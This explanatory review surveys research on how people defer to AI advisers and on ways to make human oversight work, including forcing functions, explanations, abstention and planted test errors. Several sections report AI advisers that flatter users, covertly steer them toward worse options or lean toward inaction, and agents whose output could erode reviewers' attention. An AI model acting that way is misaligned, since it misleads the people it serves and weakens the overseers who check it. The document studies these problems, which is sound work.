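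The stakes were also low, because the trial's participants had little reason to care which measure of farm productivity they used. The computational social scientist Jana Lasser was not surprised by the result, because researchers have long known how much studies depend on discretionary choices. In *Will we soon vote on system prompts for governments?*, Lasser (2026) suspects that people are easier to influence when a task matters little to them, and that the influence also depends on how the agent's bias fits with their own. A doctor who has argued for one treatment for 20 years may resist an agent that favours another, but the trial can't show how strongly.

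### Persuasion or deference

Reviewers who change their minds after hearing a good argument are not failing at their job. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. The agent in the trial gave honest reasons for defensible options, and its lean did not lead anyone to an unsound method. People who find an argument convincing can also be expected to repeat it. Analysts explaining why they compared changes over time would not normally name the colleague who suggested it, so the 15 per cent figure is weak evidence that anyone was hiding the agent's role or unaware of it.

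Other details look more like deference. On 77 per cent of the decisions, the agent stated its preference before the participant took a position. On 39 per cent, the participant neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. The agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option. Most participants therefore heard the case for only one option, and would have heard an equally honest case for the other if the coin had landed differently.

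A one-sided argument is good evidence only if the listener has reason to think that the speaker chose the better side. If an analyst believes that an agent picks the better method 80 per cent of the time, following the agent is sensible. In the trial, the agent's preference carried no information, but participants could not know that. Their behaviour may have been reasonable given what they believed, but it provided almost no check on the agent. Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether participants were persuaded or merely went along. An experiment could help to distinguish these explanations by having some agents state a preference without giving reasons. If people followed those agents just as often, the arguments would have had little effect on their choices.

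On questions whose answers can be checked, people do follow arguments they have barely examined. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) call this *cognitive surrender*, which means adopting AI output with minimal scrutiny in place of both intuition and deliberate thought. In three preregistered experiments, 1,372 people answered questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose puzzles have an obvious but wrong answer. In the best known, a bat and ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs five.

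Participants could consult a chatbot whose hidden instructions made it answer some questions correctly and others incorrectly. In the first experiment, access to the chatbot raised participants' accuracy by about 25 percentage points when the chatbot was right and lowered it by about 15 when the chatbot was wrong, compared with no chatbot. Using the chatbot also made people more confident, even when it misled them. Paying participants for correct answers and giving them immediate feedback improved performance but did not eliminate the effect.

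These figures also show why relying on AI can be sensible. If people's responses stayed the same, a chatbot would improve their average accuracy whenever it was right more than 37.5 per cent of the time, since 25 × 0.375 = 15 × 0.625. The Algorithmic Bridge notes that the experiments used GPT-4o, an older model, and that current models would seldom fail such puzzles unless told to. In PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, Shaw said that surrender isn't always bad and that the important thing is to know when AI is doing one's thinking. But on a question with no right answer, nobody can calculate such a threshold, and feedback can't teach people when to be careful.

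People also follow AI advisers towards options designed to be worse. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues, published in *PNAS* in September 2026. The 233 participants rated four options for a financial or emotional problem, such as choosing a fitness tracker or responding to criticism at work, before and after consulting an AI adviser. One option was best in each scenario, but some advisers were secretly set up to promote an inferior one. This raised the odds that participants would prefer the inferior option by a factor of roughly five to eight. In the financial scenarios, 87 and 79 per cent of participants still called the two kinds of misaligned adviser helpful, compared with 97.5 per cent for a neutral one. The soundness of both of Claude Code's possible recommendations therefore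 doesn't alone explain why the analysts were willing to follow it.

Prose can change opinions even when it contains no real argument. Requarth cites a study in *Science Advances* in which people received biased autocomplete suggestions while writing essays on disputed topics such as the death penalty. Their attitudes moved towards the bias, and most did not notice. Warning them beforehand did not prevent the shift, and telling them afterwards did not reverse it. Warnings did help somewhat in the experiments with the invented disease, perhaps because those participants could compare the advice with a picture.

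When models do argue, they can now be more persuasive than skilled people. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, summarises a June 2026 study by the UK AI Security Institute in which frontier models changed people's views on policy by about five points more than champion debaters and professional canvassers did. Tadepalli also argues that this persuasive power has not appeared outside experiments. That is reassuring about elections, where voters can ignore a chatbot, but less so for an analyst who has to work with an agent all day and has already asked for its opinion.

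### Advisers that agree with the user

A model can also fail as an adviser through *sycophancy*, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), which *Science* published in March 2026, measured how common sycophancy is in advice and its effects on people. The researchers tested 11 leading models and found that they endorsed users' positions nearly 50 per cent more often than human respondents did, as Requarth reports.

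Participants in the experiments considered conflicts between people, and in one study they discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model. Those who got answers from a sycophantic model were less willing to repair the conflict, for example by apologising. They also trusted that model more, rated its answers more highly and were more likely to say they would use it again. The effects appeared across a broad population, not only among people who were vulnerable or new to the technology.

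The sycophantic answers mentioned the other person in the conflict less often and were less likely to consider that person's point of view. The researchers suggest that this may explain part of the effect, though they tested the idea only in an exploratory analysis.

Measuring an adviser's influence with a coin flip would not detect this problem. If a judge tells a model that a defendant should probably stay in jail, and the model writes a persuasive memo for detention, the judge has still led the decision and will see it as their own. But the judge has lost the chance to be corrected by the advice. The defence lawyer could ask the same model about the same defendant and receive an equally persuasive memo for release.

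*Who's in Charge?* (2026) looked for such problems in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. To protect privacy, AI models rather than people classified the conversations. The paper defined three ways a conversation could leave a person less in control: it could distort their beliefs about reality, lead them to value judgments that are not truly theirs, or lead them to act against their own values. The models rated each risk from none to severe and separately recorded whether the harm seemed to have occurred, for example because the user later regretted sending a message Claude had written.

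Severe cases were rare:

| What the classifier detected | Approximate rate |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs about reality | 1 in 1,300 conversations |
| Severe potential to distort value judgments | 1 in 2,100 |
| Severe potential to distort actions | 1 in 6,000 |
| Severe vulnerability of the user | 1 in 300 |

Rare problems can still affect many people. The researchers calculate that if a chatbot has 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 of them would have severe potential to distort the user's beliefs. They found signs of actual harm less often than potential for harm.

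The rates varied with the subject. Software development made up about 40 per cent of use and carried minimal risk, while relationships and lifestyle were among the riskiest subjects. A user can often check software by running it, but has no comparable way to check whether a model has judged an absent partner fairly. Users also gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential to disempower them, so a developer that trained its models to maximise such ratings could make the problem worse.

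The estimates depend heavily on the classifier because the events are rare. If it wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severely distorting beliefs, about two-thirds of the cases it found would be false alarms. It could also miss harm that became apparent only after the conversation ended. The conversations came from private users of one company's product, so the rates are weak evidence of how often officials or doctors receive distorted advice.

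### Biases in moral advice

Models also have consistent leanings on moral questions. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025, *PNAS*) compares models' answers to moral dilemmas with people's. An earlier version, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, describes the first experiment, which gave 22 dilemmas to GPT-4, Llama 3, Claude 3 and a representative sample of 285 Americans.

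The models were more altruistic than the participants in dilemmas between self-interest and the common good. In dilemmas where a moral rule forbids a beneficial action, the models also showed a stronger *omission bias*, which is a preference for doing nothing even when acting would bring more benefit.

Most of the models also tended to answer "no", a bias that people did not share, so their advice could reverse when the researchers reworded the question. Suppose a caseworker asks a model whether to investigate a family, then whether to close the report without an investigation, and the model answers "no" both times. The answers contradict each other, but a caseworker who asks only one of the questions will not find out.

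Rewording a dilemma so that acting means answering "no" instead of "yes" separates a model's bias against action from its bias towards answering "no". Suppose people recommend action half the time under either wording, while a model recommends it in 20 per cent of cases when that means answering "yes" and in 50 per cent when it means answering "no". The model's average is 35 per cent, so it is 15 points less inclined to act than people are. Its bias towards "no" moves its advice 15 points to either side of that average, depending on the wording.

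Both biases appeared again in everyday dilemmas adapted from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that the human participants did not show the same biases in these cases. Cheung and colleagues compared models with and without chatbot fine-tuning, a part of post-training, and concluded that the fine-tuning probably caused the biases. If so, the models did not simply absorb them from human writing, and cleaner training text would not remove them.

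These models are now several generations old, and developers have since changed their training methods, so the biases may be larger or smaller in current systems. The test is easy to repeat because it needs only pairs of questions with the same meaning. An agency that plans to use a model for child protection advice could write such pairs from its own past cases and run them on each new version.

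### Whether models can correct moral and policy reasoning

Saying that a model corrects someone's moral judgment requires a standard for calling that judgment mistaken. Logical consistency is one standard that doesn't depend on any moral theory. If a model gives opposite advice on two wordings of the same choice, at least one answer must be wrong. The same test applies to people, and a model could help an official by pointing out that they had treated two similar families differently.

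Omission bias is harder to judge. Someone who cares only about consequences will see it as an error, because they consider a preventable harm equally bad whether it comes from action or inaction. Many moral philosophers hold that doing harm is worse than allowing it. A model that prefers inaction more strongly than people do may be exaggerating a human error or applying a respectable principle too rigidly. Similarly, some people see the models' greater altruism as an improvement, while others think individuals are sometimes entitled to put their own interests first.

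In public policy, a preference for inaction usually favours existing arrangements. Suppose officials in 50 agencies consult the same model about whether to change a rule, and it makes each of them 15 percentage points less likely to do so. Each official could justify their decision, and no appeal body would find a mistake in any single case. Yet the country would have seven or eight fewer reforms without anyone having decided that it should.

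Models may be most useful for pointing out what people have overlooked, such as missing evidence or the interests of someone who isn't present. The sycophancy experiments suggest that this matters, since the advice that left people more willing to repair a conflict was also more likely to mention the other person's perspective. But a model can do this only if its developer has trained it to contradict users who would rather hear that they are right. If a model helps an agency discover that its officials treat similar families differently, the agency still has to choose which treatment to extend to everyone. Leaving that choice to the model as well would replace the officials' varied leanings with those of one system.

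## Changes to design and procedure meant to improve oversight

Warnings about AI error help only somewhat, so researchers have also tried changing how reviewers receive advice and which cases they review. Some of these changes have made people less likely to accept wrong advice. Most take extra time, and several help only if the reviewer has an independent way to check the advice.

### Judging before seeing the advice

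Cognitive forcing began in medicine and aviation, with checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" that interrupt a first impression, according to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026). In an influential early test with AI advice, *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed photographs of meals to 199 people recruited online and asked them to pick out the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and choose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in three-quarters of the meals. In the rest, it failed to recognise that ingredient and suggested replacing another.

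In the ordinary designs, the advice appeared at once with an explanation. In the three forcing designs, participants either chose before seeing the advice and could then revise their answer, waited 30 seconds for the advice, or saw it only if they clicked a button. When the AI was wrong, participants found the right ingredient 8 per cent of the time with the ordinary designs and 27 per cent with the forcing designs. People without any AI found it in 49 per cent of the same meals, so forcing restored less than half of the accuracy lost to the bad advice.

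Across all the meals, however, accuracy was almost the same with forcing (57 per cent) as with the ordinary designs (56 per cent). These averages imply that forcing lowered accuracy from about 72 to 67 per cent when the AI was right. If the same rates held with a better AI, forcing would lower overall accuracy once the AI was right more than about 80 per cent of the time. That figure is imprecise, but the possibility of harm is a reason to test any remedy for accepting wrong advice on correct advice too.

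Participants followed wrong advice less often when using the designs they liked and trusted less. Forcing helped some people more than others. When the AI was wrong, people who enjoy mental effort picked both the right ingredient to replace and the best replacement 2 per cent of the time without forcing and 11 per cent with it. For everyone else, the figure rose from 3 to 6 per cent, which could be due to chance. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative AI conversations, cites a study of psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence in which three forcing methods failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations, most clearly among participants who got little enjoyment from mental effort.

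In the heart-sound experiment, Schlicker and colleagues expected participants who judged before seeing the advice to catch more errors. But in the last ten trials, when all the advice was wrong, these participants were right 52 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for those who saw the advice first. With 24 people in each group, the margin of error on that gap is about 14 percentage points, so judging first may have made no difference at that stage, but there is no sign that it helped.

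The results may differ partly because participants in the meal study could see the AI's mistake. The explanation listed the ingredients the AI had recognised, and a careful reader would notice that the list left out the potatoes in the photograph. The heart-sound model's output was only "normal" or "abnormal", so doctors who listened carefully could form their own opinion but had no evidence about why the model's answer differed from theirs.

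The model's advertised accuracy may also have had more influence on the doctors who judged first, because they kept recording answers that the model then contradicted. The order may have mattered too, because one group saw the advice just before the final answer and the other heard the recording last. The experiment can't separate these explanations. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that judging first might still preserve diagnostic skill while making diagnosis slower, but they did not test this.

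### Explaining the advice

Reviewers might recognise bad reasons for a recommendation if they can see them. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022), in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, tested this for gender bias. They had 600 people recruited online read 14 short biographies and decide whether each described a professor or a teacher. Everyone saw the same AI recommendations. Eight were right, and the six wrong ones all followed stereotypes, labelling three female professors as teachers and three male teachers as professors.

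The three groups differed only in the explanations they saw. One group saw highlighted words related to the job, such as "faculty" and "kindergarten". Another saw highlighted words that predict gender, such as "husband" and "engineering". The third saw no explanation. Both sets of highlights were genuine, because the researchers had trained two models on different vocabularies and chosen biographies on which the models agreed.

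Participants who saw the job-related words rated the model's fairness at 3.5 out of 5, compared with 2.5 for those who saw the gendered words, although the two models made the same errors. Accuracy was between 57 and 59 per cent in all three groups, with no significant differences. Someone who followed every recommendation would have scored 57 per cent.

The explanations did change how the errors were distributed between women and men. Without explanations, participants mistook 41 per cent of the women professors for teachers, but only 22 per cent of the men. This gap shrank from 19 to about ten percentage points when the explanations highlighted gendered words, and widened when they highlighted job-related ones. Participants who saw gendered words highlighted were more likely to reject stereotyped advice, whether it was right or wrong. Because a model can discriminate without using any obviously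 gendered word, an explanation that highlights job-related words can make reviewers less suspicious of a discriminatory model.

In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) tried telling people directly how biased a model was. Forty-eight Americans with no professional experience decided whether to grant parole, using profiles adapted from real COMPAS records so that race and sex were unrelated to criminal history or reoffending. Each participant made some decisions alone, some with a recommendation, and some with both a recommendation and a chart showing the size and direction of the model's racial bias and how much each input contributed to it. The researchers simulated both the charts and the recommendations, and half the recommendations were wrong.

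For each participant, the researchers measured the gap between accuracy for Black candidates and accuracy for white ones. The average gap was smallest with the chart, and the researchers concluded that the explanations had made people fairer. But participants made different numbers of decisions in each condition, and small samples produce large gaps by chance. The last column gives the average gap to expect from people who are right 60 per cent of the time for every candidate, whatever their race:

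| Condition | Decisions per person | Reported gap (points) | Gap expected by chance (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 8 | 27 | 27 |
| With a recommendation | 16 | 17 | 19 |
| With a recommendation and a chart | 32 | 11 | 14 |

People with no racial bias would therefore have produced nearly the same results. Daish and colleagues ran a simulation before the study and concluded that the unequal numbers would not distort it, but the calculation above suggests that they could explain the whole improvement. The same problem affects the reported reduction in sex bias. Repeating the experiment with equal numbers of decisions would show whether the improvements were real. Overall accuracy stayed at about 60 per cent. Participants rated the system with the chart 65 out of 100 for ease of use, compared with 73 for the plain recommendation.

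The idea behind the chart is still promising, because reviewers who see one file at a time can't discover a model's average bias on their own. Highlighted words describe how a model reached one answer, and a chart of measured bias reports the results of an audit, but neither identifies which recommendation is wrong. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants, in which explanations reduced acceptance of wrong advice only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out. A list of statistical weights usually wouldn't meet that condition, but a case summary that links each statement to a line in the file would.

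### Withholding the recommendation or arguing both sides

A system can also help people examine the evidence without recommending an answer, an approach known as *hypothesis-driven* support. In Benk and Miller's word-puzzle experiment, recommendations significantly lowered people's evidence threshold, but hypothesis-driven support did not. Its estimated shift was 0.09, about half the shift from a plain recommendation, so the study can't rule out a small effect.

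Participants who explored the evidence spent an average of 48.5 seconds on each puzzle, compared with 28.9 seconds for those who received a plain recommendation, and were no more accurate. At those speeds, a reviewer with 100 files would need 81 minutes instead of 48. A forensic laboratory might accept the longer reviews to avoid extra false matches, but a benefits office with a backlog would probably want evidence of better decisions first. Exploration may have a longer-term benefit, since the group that explored the evidence without a recommendation improved most with practice at telling the puzzles apart.

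Another group in the experiment received a recommendation and could also explore alternative interpretations. Their evidence threshold fell by 0.21, about as much as with the recommendation alone, so offering alternatives did not undo the effect of seeing an answer first.

Another proposal is for an adviser to present the best case for each option and leave the choice to the user. The Anthropic trial is the closest of these experiments to a test of this, but its agent mostly argued for one option, so the trial can't show whether a balanced presentation would have preserved the analysts' independence. A follow-up could give some analysts an agent that argues equally well for both options and randomly vary which comes first. If the order alone changed their choices, even a balanced presentation would be steering them. The researchers would also have to check that analysts still made fewer serious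 mistakes with the agent's help.

Asking users for their view before they see the AI's advice has been tested in tasks involving meals and heart sounds, but hardly at all in long conversations with language models. *AI Watchdog* reports no known test of cognitive forcing as a defence against manipulation in such conversations. A sycophantic model may also simply agree with the user's opinion after reading it, so an institution that wants an independent first judgment should record it where the model can't see it.

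### Letting the model abstain or decide alone

A model could also refuse to advise on cases it is likely to get wrong. *Algorithmic Guardrails for Echocardiography AI* (Kabra, Al-Kindi and Balakrishnan, 2026) develops a way to do this for echocardiograms, ultrasound recordings of the heart. Doctors use them to estimate the *ejection fraction*, the percentage of its blood that the left ventricle pumps out with each beat. A low value can indicate heart failure.

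The researchers tested two existing models on 4,010 recordings from 1,208 patients. The models' estimates were off by an average of 6.6 and 6.3 percentage points, and both tended to overestimate low values, which could make a failing heart look healthier than it was. To predict these errors, the researchers used the patterns that neural networks detect in a recording to find similar past recordings. If a model had done badly on those, the system withheld the model's estimate. Poor views of the heart and recordings made with a contrast agent were two common sources of error.

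A hospital can choose how much expected error to tolerate. A stricter limit makes the remaining estimates more accurate but leaves more recordings without an estimate. Averaged over all possible limits, the error in the remaining estimates was about five points for both models, though this figure comes from fewer examinations than the overall errors do.

When a model abstains, people have to do the work instead. Suppose a model is wrong on 100 of 1,000 scans and abstains on 200, including 60 it would have got wrong. Its error rate on the other 800 falls from 10 to 5 per cent, but doctors now have 200 unusually difficult scans to read without advice. The study used old records from one hospital and involved no doctors, so it doesn't show how well they would read the rejected scans. A hospital would also have to check whether the model abstained more often for some groups of patients, who might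 then wait longer for a diagnosis.

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, developed a method for deciding which cases a model should handle alone and what it should tell people about the others. It starts from a model whose probabilities are *calibrated*, meaning that statements to which it gives a 70 per cent chance of being true are true 70 per cent of the time. Let *x* be the model's probability that a statement is true. If the model decides alone, it picks the more likely answer and is right with probability

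max(*x*, 1 − *x*)

Let *V*(*x*) be the probability that a person who sees the model's probability *x* gives the right answer. To maximise accuracy, an institution should automate a case when *V*(*x*) is lower than max(*x*, 1 − *x*) and otherwise leave it to a person. For example, if the model gives a probability of 95 per cent and people who see that figure are right 88 per cent of the time, the model should decide alone. If the model gives 55 per cent and people are right 70 per cent of the time, a person should decide.

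The researchers estimated *V* in a fact-checking experiment whose participants could search the web. They used it to predict how five arrangements would perform, then tested the predictions on another group. *A Sufficient Statistic for Designing and Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), an amendment to their registered plan, set this group's size at 2,000 people. Every prediction was within 1.6 percentage points of the result.

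The most accurate arrangement automated the cases where the model was confident and left the rest to people, who saw the model's probability. Hiding the probability in those remaining cases was about as accurate, so almost all the gains came from dividing up the work rather than from giving people advice. Asking people for their own estimates and combining these optimally with the model's would not have noticeably improved accuracy either.

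A court that must leave every decision to a judge can't use this arrangement. When people had to decide every case, they did best when they saw the model's probability, and significantly better than without AI help. A three-level display, from likely false to likely true, worked about as well as the exact probability.

The participants used GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024. The researchers later estimated that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model in mid-2026, the best arrangement would send a much smaller but still substantial share of statements to people, and would be only negligibly more accurate than full automation. This greatly weakens the argument that human reviewers improve accuracy on tasks like this one.

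Selective automation also removes the reviewer from the cases where the model is confidently wrong. A model can be well calibrated on average but overconfident about one group of people, and nobody would then look at their files before the decisions took effect. An institution that automates confident cases would need to check random samples of them and test the model on each group separately. The formula is also based only on accuracy, so a court can't use it to decide when a defendant is owed a hearing.

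### Keeping reviewers capable of oversight

The remedies described so far apply to a single decision. Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that overseeing AI agents also wears down the abilities people need to do it. They build on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who described an "irony of automation" in 1983: the more a system does, the less practice and awareness its operator has when it fails.

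An AI agent typically asks its user for permission many times during a task. The requests are mostly harmless, so the user learns to approve them without reading. The agent also produces plans, tool calls and intermediate results faster than anyone can follow. Experienced programmers take shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will follow its plan. Because they do less hands-on work, they also understand less of the code they are supposed to check.

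Developers could unintentionally make this worse. If they train an agent on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training will reward confident summaries that are easy to skim, which would make careful review even less likely. Mitchell and colleagues present this feedback loop as a possibility and have not observed it in a deployed system. Their evidence for lost skill comes partly from self-reports and early studies, and the colonoscopy results show that skill loss isn't inevitable.

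Proposed changes involve both developers and employers. Developers could limit what an agent may do without permission and let software check anything that doesn't require judgment. The agent could then finish a logical unit of work and present all its changes together, instead of interrupting the user at every step. Before a serious action, the system could ask the user what assumption their approval depends on.

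Employers could schedule breaks, rotate staff between tasks and have them regularly do the work without AI. They could also choose overseers who don't benefit when the agent's work is approved, and drop targets that reward speed. Unlike prompts on a screen, these measures don't depend on a tired person noticing that they are tired. But they take staff time, and a small office may not have enough people to rotate.

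An employer could also check the records for signs that reviewers are paying less attention. If review times fall while approval rates stay the same, or reviewers no longer ask for more information when the stakes are higher, they may have stopped checking. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance and that people may adapt to the measure. For example, a reviewer who has to spend at least two minutes on each file can leave it open and do something else.

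The paper also answers the objection that better explanations and logs would be enough. It agrees that better tools are part of the solution, but points out that no interface can prevent fatigue at the end of a long shift. Its list of measures combines research on earlier technology with some new ideas, and the paper did not test them on agents. One measure, asking users to record a judgment first, did not help in the heart-sound experiment, so employers should test these measures before relying on them.

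### Testing reviewers with planted errors

Under any design, an institution can test its reviewers by planting known errors. Mitchell and colleagues call these *canaries* and suggest that a reviewer who misses them should get a break, a different task or more training. An institution could also set a minimum catch rate and not count case-by-case review as a safeguard if reviewers fall below it.

The minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch should follow from what the institution promises. Suppose a hospital's model is wrong in 5 per cent of cases, and the hospital tells its regulator that review reduces this to 1 per cent. Its reviewers would have to catch at least 80 per cent of the errors, and more if they sometimes overturn correct advice.

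The hospital plants 50 errors among ordinary cases, and the reviewers catch 40. That is 80 per cent, but because the sample is small, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 67 to 89 per cent. If the true rate were 67 per cent, reviewers would miss a third of the model's errors, leaving 1.65 per cent of all cases wrong instead of 1 per cent. For the whole interval to be above 80 per cent, they would have to catch 46 of 50 planted errors (92 per cent) or 172 of 200 (86 per cent). A larger test therefore makes good reviewers less likely to fail by chance.

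The hospital must also count how often reviewers overturn right advice, since someone who rejects everything will catch every planted error. Suppose the model is wrong in 5 per cent of cases, and reviewers catch 80 per cent of its wrong advice but overturn 2 per cent of its right advice. They leave 1 per cent of cases wrong and introduce errors in another 1.9 per cent. The total error rate of 2.9 per cent is better than the model's, but nearly three times the rate the hospital promised.

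The planted errors have to resemble real ones, including the kinds that people tend to miss. The Greek teachers corrected harsh marks less when they thought an AI had given them, so a test for benefits officers should include both wrongful refusals and wrongful payments. Splitting the 50 errors equally between two kinds makes the estimate for each kind less certain. If reviewers caught 20 of the 25 wrongful refusals, the interval for the share caught would run from 61 to 91 per cent. Results for individual reviewers would be less certain still, unless each saw many planted errors.

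Someone must also remove every planted error before it can affect a real person. Reviewers may check more carefully than usual if they know they are being tested, so the institution should spread the errors over ordinary working weeks. It could require a passing result before approving a system and repeat the test as staff and models change.

A good result shows only that reviewers can catch the kinds of error the testers thought to plant. Testers can insert a wrong date of birth or a missed tumour, but not a wrong answer to a question on which competent people disagree. Planted errors also can't show whether reviewers would notice a bias that appears only across thousands of cases.
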